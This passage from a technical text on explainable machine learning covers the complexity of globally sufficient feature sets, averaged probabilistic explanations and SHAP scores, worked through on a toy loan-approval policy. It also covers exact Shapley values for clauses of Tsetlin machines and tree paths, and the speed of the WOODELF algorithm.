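| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete / easy | Easy / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / easy | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
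| Is this feature necessary? | Easy / easy | Easy / easy | Easy / coNP-complete |
| On what share of inputs does the label stay the same? | Easy / easy | #P-complete / #P-complete | #P-complete / #P-complete |

For a tree, we can test whether a set of features is globally sufficient by comparing pairs of leaves with different labels. If the paths to two such leaves are compatible on the chosen features, the set is not sufficient. In the loan tree, income and the guarantor are not enough, because the path a, ¬b, c leads to approval and a, ¬b, ¬c to refusal. Deletion then finds the smallest sufficient set, because there is only one minimal set. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, so deletion may not find the smallest one.

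Perceptrons show the opposite pattern, since they are easier to explain for one input than globally. For one input, we can read each feature's contribution from the weights and choose the largest first. Globally, even a feature with a tiny weight matters if some combination of the other weights comes close enough to the threshold. Checking this is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is hard. A single perceptron's advantage also disappears quickly when perceptrons vote. Bassan and colleagues show that explaining an ensemble of even two linear models is intractable.

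Testing whether a set of features is globally sufficient is as hard for a Tsetlin machine as for a neural network. The empty set is sufficient only if the label never changes. For a machine that imitates a DNF, testing this means checking whether the DNF is always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. A solver can still test each feature for redundancy with one query. It looks for two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different labels, using two copies of an encoding like the one by Przybysz and colleagues. For handwritten digits, this would take 784 queries for each digit's machine, and the results would apply to every image.

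### Guarantees and averages

Global sufficiency is strict. Collateral changes the label for only two of the eight applicants, but we can't omit it. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure instead how well a set K of features determines the label on average. They draw a random input x, then a second random input z that agrees with x on K, and compute

$$\Pr\big[f(x)=f(z)\big].$$

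This is the average, over all inputs, of the probability that we used for probabilistic sufficient reasons. It reaches 1 when K is globally sufficient, provided every input has a positive probability. For the loan policy it comes to:

| Features in K | All applicants equally common | 95% have verified income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 59.0% |
| Income | 81.3% | 64.4% |
| Guarantor | 56.3% | 70.3% |
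| Income and guarantor | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Guarantor and collateral | 62.5% | 92.9% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

When all applicants are equally common, income is by far the best single feature. When almost everyone has income, the guarantor is a better choice, and the best pair leaves out income. The policy, its prime implicants and its smallest globally sufficient set are the same in both columns.

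Averaging over everyone makes a minimal set easier to compute. For a single decision, fixing another feature could lower the probability, so the deletion algorithm could stop too early. Adding a feature never lowers the average probability. For example, adding the guarantor to income raises it from 81.3% to 87.5%. If a set misses the target, so does every smaller set inside it, so one pass of deletion is enough to find a minimal set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that for decision trees, finding a minimal set takes polynomial time in the averaged version but is NP-hard in the local one.

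Choosing the best set of a fixed size is harder. A greedy program that adds one feature at a time can miss features that are informative only together. For XOR with evenly split inputs, neither feature alone improves on the 50% we get from knowing nothing, but both together give 100%. Koriche and Bounia's method finds such interactions by estimating how strongly the label depends on combinations of features. It needs only the model's outputs, and with high probability it finds a set within a chosen margin ε of the best. Its running time includes a factor of (ck/ε)ᵏ, where k is the maximum size of the set and c is the largest number of values a feature can take, so the method suits short explanations. The guarantee requires independent features, which rules out thermometer bits. In tests on neural networks, the method found the best set more often than a greedy program, especially for larger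 k.

Averaged SHAP scores are also global summaries of this second type, and they depend on the mix of inputs. For a model with thousands of features, an average is often the only useful summary, because the smallest globally sufficient set may include nearly all of them. But a low average can't show that a feature is irrelevant. If a protected feature decided one application in a million, its effect on the average would be too small to notice, and only a logical test over all inputs could reliably detect that effect.

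## SHAP scores for a Boolean classifier

SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the features, whereas a sufficient reason only lists the features that guarantee it. SHAP gives each feature a signed number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output. The method comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how a group should share what its members earn together.

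### Dividing what a group earns

In a cooperative game, a value function v assigns a number to every coalition, which is any subset of the players. Suppose the players are a, b and c, and a coalition earns 1 if it includes a and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S∪{i}) − v(S). It depends on which players are already in S. For example, b adds 1 to {a} but nothing to {a,c}, which already earns 1.

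The Shapley value lets the players join one at a time and averages each player's contribution over all possible orders. With n players in a set N, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In our game, b completes a winning group only in the order a, b, c, and c only in the order a, c, b. Player a completes it in the other four orders, so the values for a, b and c are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

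Four axioms single out this formula when v(∅) = 0:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N), the earnings of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: the values of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the games' values.

Shapley's own list, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces, has only three axioms, because his version of efficiency already covers null players.

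*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches why no other formula satisfies all four. The proof starts with simple games that assign 1 to any coalition containing a certain group T, and 0 to the rest. Everyone outside T is a null player and gets zero. By symmetry and efficiency, the members of T get equal shares of 1. All other games are weighted sums of these simple ones, so linearity fixes what each player gets in them too. Our game is the one for {a,b} plus the one for {a,c} minus the one for {a,b,c}. Player a therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as before.

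### The score of a feature value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The players are the feature values of the input x, and a coalition's value is the model's expected output when we know only those features. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, state it for a Boolean classifier f and a distribution D over inputs:

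$$v(S)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[f(z)\mid z_i=x_i\text{ for all }i\in S\big].$$

The SHAP score of a feature is its Shapley value in this game. Arenas and colleagues work with product distributions, where each feature is 1 with its own probability, independently of the others. If all these probabilities are 1/2, every input is equally likely. When no feature is known, the game's value is the average label rather than zero, so the scores add up to f(x) minus that average.

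For Applicant 1, who has income and a guarantor but no collateral, the eight values under uniform inputs are:

| What we know | Expected label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 |
| a = 1 | 3/4 |
| b = 1 | 1/2 |
| c = 0 | 1/4 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, c = 0 | 1/2 |
| b = 1, c = 0 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1 |

Each order of learning the three facts then gives three marginal contributions:

| Order | Income (a) | Guarantor (b) | Collateral (c) |
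|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 3/8 | 4/8 | −2/8 |
| b, a, c | 4/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 4/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 2/8 | 4/8 | −1/8 |
| c, b, a | 4/8 | 2/8 | −1/8 |
| Average | 10/24 | 7/24 | −2/24 |

The scores add up to 15/24, or 5/8, which is the label, 1, minus the average label, 3/8. A positive score means the feature's value pushes towards approval, and a negative one towards refusal. Collateral gets −2/24 because learning that it is missing lowers the expected label if we don't yet know about the guarantor, and makes no difference once we do. Collateral is irrelevant to this decision by the test of sufficient reasons, and researchers disagree about whether its nonzero score is a fault.

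For Applicant 2, who has all three features, the same calculation gives (11/24, 2/24, 2/24). The guarantor's score falls from 7/24 to 2/24 because this applicant's collateral would secure the loan even without a guarantor.

### What happens to the unknown features

The definition above uses the conditional value function, which averages over inputs that agree with x on the known features. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare it with two others. The interventional value function keeps the known features of x and takes the unknown ones from a randomly drawn input z, whatever the known features are. The baseline value function takes them from one fixed reference input r:

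$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[f(x_S;z_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S;r_{\bar S}).$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. If the features are independent, the conditional and interventional versions are equal, so the loan scores above are the same under both.

With correlated features they can disagree completely. Take the lender who looks only at income, and suppose that half of the applicants have both verified income and a guarantor, while the other half have neither. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, analyse this function and distribution in abstract form. For an applicant with both features:

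| Value function | Nothing known | Income known | Guarantor known | Both known | Scores: income, guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Baseline (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The conditional version gives the guarantor half of the credit, although the lender never looks at it, because having a guarantor implies that the applicant has income. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axioms apply to the game v and not to the model f, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The guarantor is a null player in the interventional game but not in the conditional one. Each value function has its own unique set of scores, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which set to use.

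Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. In their view, the question is how the output would change if we set some of the program's inputs ourselves, which would leave the other inputs unchanged. For this lender, that means running the model on people who have income and no guarantor, and nobody like that applies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious flaw, and objects to the conditional version because it requires an extra model of how the features depend on one another. It also notes that some researchers want explanations to pick up indirect influence. I expect an auditor who suspects that income is a proxy for a protected trait would want that too.

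Averaging over matching records in the data doesn't solve the modelling problem. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of an input's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data, all its features get equal scores, because whichever feature comes first in an order already identifies the record and gets the whole contribution for that order.

An interventional score is the average of the baseline scores over randomly drawn reference inputs, so the baseline scores help to explain it. For Applicant 1, collateral's baseline score is −1/6 with reference (0,0,1), −1/2 with (1,0,1), and 0 with the other six possible references. The two references that give nonzero scores both have collateral and no guarantor. The average over all eight is −1/12, the −2/24 we found above. If we use only (0,0,0) as the reference, Applicant 1's scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0). Applicant 2's are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), because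 the game is then the three-person game we started with.

### The vote sum and the label

The vote sum and the label of a voting classifier define different games. The loan machine's average vote sum is −1/4, so scores for the vote sum must add up to 5/4 for Applicant 1 and 9/4 for Applicant 2. Scores for the label add up to 5/8 for both applicants, because the label doesn't record the margin.

Scores for different outputs can disagree about whether a feature matters. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study a credit-style model that adds two independent, normally distributed features and a constant, and accepts when the total is at least zero. Suppose the constant is 1, the features have mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and an applicant is average on both. Both features then score zero for the total, but Kumar and Chandran's formulas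 give them scores of about 0.24 and 0.09 for the decision. The decision scores are positive because only 67% of all applicants are accepted, and learning that this applicant's values are average rules out the low values that lead to rejection. Kumar and Chandran also found inputs for which a feature's score changes sign between two outputs, and inputs for which the most important feature changes.

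The disagreement also affects global rankings. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) ranks a model's features in a different order for log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) than for probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) recommends log-odds for models whose top probability is often above 0.95. When a probability is that high, strong evidence can barely change it, so the scores for probabilities are too small.

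### Estimating the scores by sampling

Calculating SHAP scores exactly requires the value of every feature set. The number of sets grows from eight with three features to more than a million with twenty. Some rule-based models allow faster exact methods. For a black box, the scores are usually estimated by sampling.

The simplest way to estimate a SHAP score is to draw random orders and average the feature's contributions. In the table for Applicant 1, the guarantor's contribution ranges from 1/8 to 4/8. Its true score is 0.29, and an estimate from 100 random orders would have a standard error of about 0.016. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

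KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, estimates all the scores together by linear regression. It looks for the scores that minimize

$$\sum_{S}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,$$

where S runs over all sets except the empty and the full one, and the scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅). With every set included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP samples some of the sets.

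With three features, all six sets have equal weight, so we can do the regression by hand. Suppose the sample for Applicant 1 contains {a}, {b,c}, {b} and {a,c}, but not {c} or {a,b}. The best fit is then (10.5/24, 7.5/24, −3/24) instead of (10/24, 7/24, −2/24). The regression forces the estimates to add up to 15/24 in either case, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

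The error comes from interactions between features. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if a coalition's value is the sum of its members' separate contributions, KernelSHAP is exact once the sample has enough different sets to determine the regression. Real models can be far from additive. On one language task in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the linear fit had a median R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of only 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log-odds.

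The choice of sets also affects accuracy. KernelSHAP favours very small and nearly complete sets, which Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call a heuristic choice. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, picks a size uniformly at random and then a random set of that size. They prove that about n log n evaluations of the value function are enough for a regression fit close to the best possible, which also limits the error in the scores. In their experiments, its average error was about half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. Later work proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well. For the family of estimators it studies, *Adalina* (2026) derives an optimal choice of sizes that lies between those of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP.

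Regression estimates also have some bias. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), attempts to remove it have usually made the estimates much noisier. One of the paper's methods approximates the value function with a tree-based model. When that approximation is good and the sample is large, the method's error can be several orders of magnitude below Leverage SHAP's. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives a variant that estimates its own standard errors, so users can check whether they have sampled enough. It stops sampling when the largest standard error is a small enough fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

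Software usually estimates v(S) from a limited background sample, and drawing more sets doesn't remove the error in that estimate. With 100 random loan applicants, the estimate of the average label, which is 3/8, has a standard error of about 0.05, more than half the size of Applicant 1's collateral score. The conditional version adds another error because the conditional distributions are usually unknown and have to be approximated (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

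### From local scores to a global ranking

To rank features for the whole model, people commonly average the absolute SHAP scores over many inputs. Here are the label scores for all eight kinds of applicant, in twenty-fourths:

| Applicant (a b c) | Income | Guarantor | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 10 | 7 | −2 |
| 1 0 1 | 10 | −2 | 7 |
| 1 0 0 | 5 | −7 | −7 |
| 0 1 1 | −11 | 1 | 1 |
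| 0 1 0 | −10 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 0 1 | −10 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean absolute score | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The global scores are therefore (3/8, 1/8, 1/8). Income has the largest, but these scores don't show the direction of each effect or that the guarantor's score ranges in size from 1/24 to 7/24.

Keeping the signs doesn't help here, because the signed average, which Marzouk and colleagues use as the global score, is zero for every feature in the loan policy. With the conditional value function, it is zero for any model if we average over the same distribution that defines the scores. Whichever features we know, the expected output averages out to the overall mean, so learning another feature doesn't change it on average. A signed average is more useful for a selected group, such as approved applicants. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*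 (2026) reports it together with the share of examples whose score has the majority sign. For each loan feature that share is 50%, the lowest possible when no score is zero, which shows that the average conceals opposite effects.

The ranking also depends on who applies. If 95% of applicants have verified income and the other two features stay evenly split and independent, the mean absolute SHAP scores become about (0.07, 0.24, 0.24), and income drops from first to last. RuleFit's importance scores still rank income first for the same applicants.

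A model can use a feature whose average SHAP score is zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this for interventional SHAP in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, using data points on a ring. It can also happen in a voting machine. Suppose the features are verified income (a), a guarantor (b) and collateral (c). Half of the applicants have a guarantor, the other half have collateral, nobody has both, and half of each group has verified income. The machine has positive clauses a∧b and a∧c, each with weight 1, and a negative clause a∧b∧c with weight 12. The negative clause never fires on a real applicant, so the vote sum is 1 for everyone with verified income and 0 for everyone without.

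Yet income's interventional score for the vote sum is exactly zero for every one of these applicants. For (1,1,0), income adds 1/2 when nothing else is known, −9/4 when only the guarantor is known, 1/4 when only the lack of collateral is known, and 1/2 when both are known. Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these contributions sum to zero. The −9/4 arises because the value function draws collateral independently of the guarantor, so the machine is also evaluated on people who have both a guarantor and collateral.

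As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the scores. The shuffled data also contain the impossible applicants, and income's score for someone with all three features is then −2.75. They prove that if a feature's average absolute score is small on such data, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output there. The proof also covers KernelSHAP's scores, even when they are poor estimates of the true Shapley values.

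## Exact Shapley values of conjunctions and their link to rule scores

A Tsetlin machine's vote sum is a weighted sum of clauses, with a weight of 1 for positive clauses and −1 for negative ones. By linearity, its Shapley values are

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(C_j).$$

So we can explain the vote sum exactly if we know the Shapley values of a single clause. A short formula for these values predates both SHAP and the Tsetlin machine. *Marginal Contribution Nets* (Ieong and Shoham, 2005) gives a compact way to describe economic games, such as manufacturers bargaining jointly with suppliers. It uses rules like "if a and b take part and c does not, add 5", and the value of a group is the sum of the values of the rules that apply to it. With features in place of players, this is a vote sum. The paper does not discuss classifiers, and the comparisons with literal counts and RuleFit below are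 our own derivations.

### One clause and one reference input

Baseline SHAP switches the features one at a time, in random order, from their values in the reference input r to their values in the input x. A literal that is true at both x and r never stops the clause from firing, so we can ignore it. If a literal is false at both, the clause never fires and every feature gets a Shapley value of zero.

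Otherwise, let P be the set of features whose literals are true only at x, and N the set whose literals are true only at r. The clause fires when all of P has joined and none of N has. A feature in P therefore switches the clause on if it joins after the rest of P and before all of N. A feature in N switches the clause off if it joins after all of P and before the rest of N. Counting the orders in which this happens gives

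$$\phi_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(|P|-1)!\,|N|!}{(|P|+|N|)!} & \text{if } i\in P,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{|P|!\,(|N|-1)!}{(|P|+|N|)!} & \text{if } i\in N,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose Applicant 1 has income and a guarantor, and the reference applicant has only collateral. For the clause a∧b, both features are in P and each gets 1/2. For a∧c, income is in P and collateral is in N. Neither applicant satisfies a∧c, but an intermediate mixture of the two does if income joins before collateral. Income therefore gets 1/2 and collateral gets −1/2. These scores sum to zero because the clause has the same output at x and r, but they still change the features' totals.

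Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove the same formula for a path in a decision tree. A path can test the same numeric feature twice, so they add that every score is zero if x passes only one of those tests and r passes only the other. Suppose a path requires a value of at least 3 and below 7, x has the value 2 and r has the value 8. Neither value is in the interval, so switching between them can never satisfy the path. A Tsetlin machine with thermometer bits treats the two conditions as separate features, and the formula gives one a score of 1/2 and the other −1/2. For this clause, the two scores add up to zero, which is the correct score for the numeric feature.

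### Averaging over all inputs

Averaging these baseline scores over the reference inputs gives the interventional scores. If all inputs are equally likely, a clause of length n fires on a share 2⁻ⁿ of them. When it fires on x, its literals are interchangeable and must share the difference between its output, 1, and its average output equally. Each literal's feature therefore gets

$$\frac{1-2^{-n}}{n}.$$

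For a clause that doesn't fire, let t be the number of literals that are true at x and f the number that are false. Only references that make all f false literals true can contribute. Averaging the baseline formula over them gives

$$\phi_{\text{true}}=2^{-n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\binom{t-1}{k-1}\frac{(k-1)!\,f!}{(k+f)!},\qquad \phi_{\text{false}}=-2^{-n}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{t}{k}\frac{k!\,(f-1)!}{(k+f)!},$$

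where k is the number of the t true literals that are false at the reference. For a clause with three literals, the scores are:

| Literals true at the input | Score of each true literal | Score of each false literal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7/24 | – |
| 2 | 2/24 | −7/24 |
| 1 | 1/24 | −2/24 |
| 0 | – | −1/24 |

If only one literal is false, its score is the negative of a literal's score in a firing clause. To see why, suppose a and b are true and c is false. The clauses a∧b∧c and a∧b∧¬c add up to a∧b, which doesn't depend on c, so c's scores in the two clauses sum to zero. Its score is 7/24 in the second clause, which fires, so it is −7/24 in the first.

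A clause contributes much less to the Shapley values when more of its literals are false. In a clause with ten literals, a single false literal has a Shapley value of about −0.100, but if two are false, each has a value of only about −0.011.

### The votes on the two loan applicants

Here are the contributions of the four loan clauses to the scores for income, guarantor and collateral, after multiplying by the clause weights:

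| Clause | Weight | Applicant 1 (1,1,0) | Applicant 2 (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a∧b | 1 | 3/8, 3/8, 0 | 3/8, 3/8, 0 |
| a∧c | 1 | 1/8, 0, −3/8 | 3/8, 0, 3/8 |
| ¬a | −1 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
| ¬b∧¬c | −1 | 0, 3/8, −1/8 | 0, 1/8, 1/8 |
| Vote sum | | **1, 3/4, −1/2** | **5/4, 1/2, 1/2** |

The scores add up to 5/4 and 9/4, as required.

Most of collateral's −1/2 for Applicant 1 comes from a∧c, which would fire if the applicant had collateral. The rest comes from the negative clause ¬b∧¬c, which is more likely to fire without collateral. The applicant has one fewer vote for lack of collateral but still gets the loan, and collateral's score for the label was only −2/24.

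### What clause counting leaves out

We can turn the local literal counts, which give a point for every firing positive clause, into SHAP scores for the vote sum in three steps:

| Step | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal count | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Replace each point with (1−2⁻ⁿ)/n | 3/8, 3/8, 0 | 3/4, 3/8, 3/8 |
| Add positive clauses that don't fire | 1/2, 3/8, −3/8 | 3/4, 3/8, 3/8 |
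| Add negative clauses | 1, 3/4, −1/2 | 5/4, 1/2, 1/2 |

Clause counting therefore omits the division by clause length, the positive clauses that don't fire, and the negative clauses. In a weighted machine, it also omits the weights. For features with the value 0, the same steps start from the count of negated literals.

If we compare the input with a reference of all zeros instead of averaging over references, the first step divides 1 equally among the plain literals in each firing positive clause. The negated literals get 0 because they are true at both the input and the reference.

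Dividing by clause length can reverse a ranking. Suppose one feature appears in three firing clauses with ten literals each, and another is the only literal in one firing clause. Their counts are 3 and 1, but their contributions to the SHAP scores are about 0.30 and 0.50.

The omission of other clauses is clearest for the refused applicant (1,0,0), whose literal counts are all zero but whose SHAP scores for the vote sum are (3/4, −3/4, −3/4). The missing guarantor contributes −3/8 because a∧b doesn't fire and another −3/8 because ¬b∧¬c does. The WAC score of Clarke and colleagues includes the second effect because it counts negative clauses, but it omits the first because it counts only clauses that fire.

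### When RuleFit gives the same scores

RuleFit includes all clauses, whether or not they fire, and divides each clause's importance equally among its features. Here are its local scores next to the others:

| Applicant | Literal count | RuleFit | SHAP, vote sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1,1,0) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 3/4, −1/2 |
| 2: (1,1,1) | 2, 1, 1 | 5/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 5/4, 1/2, 1/2 |
| (1,0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −3/4, −3/4 |
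| (0,0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 | −3/4, −1/2, −1/2 |

For Applicant 2, RuleFit and SHAP agree exactly. With uniform inputs, a clause of length n has coverage 2⁻ⁿ, so RuleFit gives each feature (1−2⁻ⁿ)/n if the clause fires and 2⁻ⁿ/n if it doesn't, times the size of the coefficient. The first fraction is the Shapley value when all the clause's literals are true, and the second is the size of the Shapley value when they are all false. For Applicant 2, both positive clauses have only true literals and both negative clauses have only false ones. All contributions therefore favour approval, so adding their sizes, as RuleFit does, gives the SHAP values.

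The clauses are also all true or all false for the applicant (0,0,0), but every contribution for this applicant counts against approval. RuleFit gives the correct magnitudes but omits the minus signs. It also gives this applicant the same scores as (1,0,0), although only one of them has verified income.

For Applicant 1, the clauses a∧c and ¬b∧¬c each contain one true literal and one false one, and RuleFit gives 1/8 to each feature in each clause. But only the guarantor stops ¬b∧¬c from firing, and its Shapley value for that clause is 3/8. Collateral's Shapley values are −3/8 for a∧c and −1/8 for ¬b∧¬c, but RuleFit gives it 1/8 for each. Income's score is correct only because the true literal in a∧c also happens to have a Shapley value of 1/8.

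The error grows with clause length. When exactly one of a clause's n literals is false, that literal's Shapley value is 2ⁿ−1 times as large as its RuleFit share, or 3 times for two literals and 1,023 times for ten. RuleFit divides the small difference between the clause's output and its average equally among the literals, whereas Shapley values also reflect the features' opposing effects, which partly cancel in that difference.

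Spadaccini and colleagues pointed out that even for a clause that fires, the equal split fails when some conditions hold more often than others. Suppose 95% of applicants have verified income and half have a guarantor, independently of income. For Applicant 2, the Shapley values of the clause a∧b are then 0.04 for income and 0.49 for the guarantor, while RuleFit gives each 0.26.

### Rewritten rules get the same scores

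The formula uses the literals of each clause, but its results don't depend on how we write the rules. For the lender who looks only at income, we can split the clause a into a∧b and a∧¬b. For an applicant with both features, a∧b gives income and the guarantor 3/8 each. The other clause doesn't fire, and gives income 1/8 and the guarantor −3/8. The totals are 1/2 for income and 0 for the guarantor, the same as for the original clause. The literal count gave the guarantor a full point because it ignored the second clause.

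Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, prove this in general. If two weighted sums of conjunctions have the same output for every input, the formula gives them the same Shapley values. The definition of the Shapley value uses only outputs, and the formula is equal to the definition. They illustrate this with the function

$$3(\neg x_1)+5(x_1\wedge\neg x_3)+2(\neg x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3)$$

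and an equivalent sum of five conjunctions. For an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros, both versions have the Shapley values −1.17, 0.33 and −2.17.

They also consider a simpler score, the weight of a feature's plain literals minus the weight of its negated ones. This is the unscaled word score of Shende and colleagues. It gives (0, 2, −3) for the first version and (−6, 2, 0) for the second, so the first feature goes from irrelevant to most important even though both versions represent the same function.

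The Shapley values also distinguish the XOR machine from the split lending machine, which no formula based on the four literal counts could do. For an applicant with both features, the Shapley value of b is −1/2 in the XOR machine and 0 in the split lending machine.

### From tree paths to conjunctions

Every input to a decision tree follows exactly one path, so the tree's output is the sum of its leaf values, each multiplied by 1 if the input follows the path to that leaf and by 0 otherwise. The formula can therefore explain the tree's label directly, whereas a label obtained by thresholding a sum of votes generally lacks this additive form.

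The loan tree has two paths to approval, a∧b and a∧¬b∧c. For Applicant 1, the first path has two true literals, and its Shapley values are (9/24, 9/24, 0). The second has one true literal and two false ones, and its values are (1/24, −2/24, −2/24). The sum is (10/24, 7/24, −2/24), the same scores we found earlier by going through every order of the features.

Standard SHAP software uses this idea in an algorithm called Interventional TreeSHAP, which moves down the tree and keeps track of P and N. If x and r take the same branch, it follows only that branch. If they separate at a new feature, it explores both branches, adding the feature to P on one and to N on the other. At each leaf, it applies the formula. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the algorithm was introduced in 2020 without a published proof that it works.

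Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, writes the conjunctions out explicitly. In their example, a path leads to a leaf with the value 4 and requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and a cholesterol level below 210. They compare a person with the values 35, 60 and 200 to a reference with the values 60, 80 and 180:

- Only the person passes the age test, so WOODELF adds the literal "age". It is true when the age comes from the person rather than the reference.
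- Only the reference passes the sugar test, so WOODELF adds "¬sugar".
- Both pass the cholesterol test, so WOODELF adds nothing.

If there were a test that neither passed, WOODELF would discard the path. The result here is 4(age∧¬sugar), so the leaf contributes 2 to the score for age, −2 for sugar and 0 for cholesterol.

### Explaining millions of rows

The interventional score requires averaging over a background dataset. A simple program compares every explained row with every background row, which takes too long when there are millions of each. WOODELF avoids this by recording which tests a row passes on each path to a leaf. A path with six tests has only 64 possible patterns of passes and failures. WOODELF counts how many background rows have each pattern and computes the average scores for every pattern that an explained row might have. To explain a row, it looks up the row's pattern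 for each path and adds the stored scores.

The running time therefore depends on the sum of the two row counts instead of their product. PLTreeShap, an algorithm from 2023, had already achieved this, but WOODELF mostly uses operations on whole arrays, which run quickly on CPUs and GPUs.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on two datasets, using 100 trees with a maximum depth of six. The IEEE-CIS dataset, which covers fraudulent transactions, has 472,432 rows to explain and 118,108 background rows. The KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which covers network attacks, has about 3.0 million rows to explain and 4.9 million background rows.

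| Task | Dataset | PLTreeShap, CPU | WOODELF, CPU | WOODELF, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | IEEE-CIS | 245 s | 12 s | 10 s |
| SHAP scores | KDD Cup | 44 min | 162 s | 16 s |
| Interaction values | IEEE-CIS | 597 s (estimate) | 19 s | 12 s |
| Interaction values | KDD Cup | 105 min (estimate) | 262 s | 19 s |

WOODELF was 16 to 31 times as fast on a CPU and 24 to 333 times as fast on a GPU, where the GPU figures compare it with PLTreeShap on a CPU. The existing GPU program was far slower for the SHAP scores, with estimated times of 14 hours and three months, and no earlier GPU program could compute the interaction values. The estimates for interaction values come from runs on 10,000 rows. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the programs explained trees from different software libraries. This hardly matters for the comparison with the standard SHAP software, which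 Nadel and Wettenstein estimate would need eight years to compute the SHAP scores on the KDD Cup data. In a check on 1,000 rows, the two programs' scores differed by at most 0.00001.

WOODELF can also compute path-dependent SHAP, which uses no background data. This variant estimates the effect of an unknown feature from the number of training rows that went down each branch. It was already fast to compute. On the IEEE-CIS data, an existing GPU program took 0.9 seconds and WOODELF took 3.3. But path-dependent SHAP is less reliable, because the tests above a given test determine which rows reach it. If applicants with verified income are more likely to have a guarantor, the row counts at a guarantor test on the verified-income branch will overestimate how common guarantors are. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore get different path-dependent scores, much as equivalent clauses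 can get different literal counts.

### Interactions between features

The interaction values in the table measure how one feature's Shapley value changes when another feature switches from always missing to always present. They also add up over clauses, and Nadel and Wettenstein give a similar formula for them. For two features in P, the interaction value of a clause with weight w is

$$\frac{w}{(|P|-1)\binom{|P|+|N|-1}{|P|-1}}.$$

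The same formula applies to two features in N, with P and N exchanged. If one feature is in P and the other is in N, the value has the opposite sign to w.

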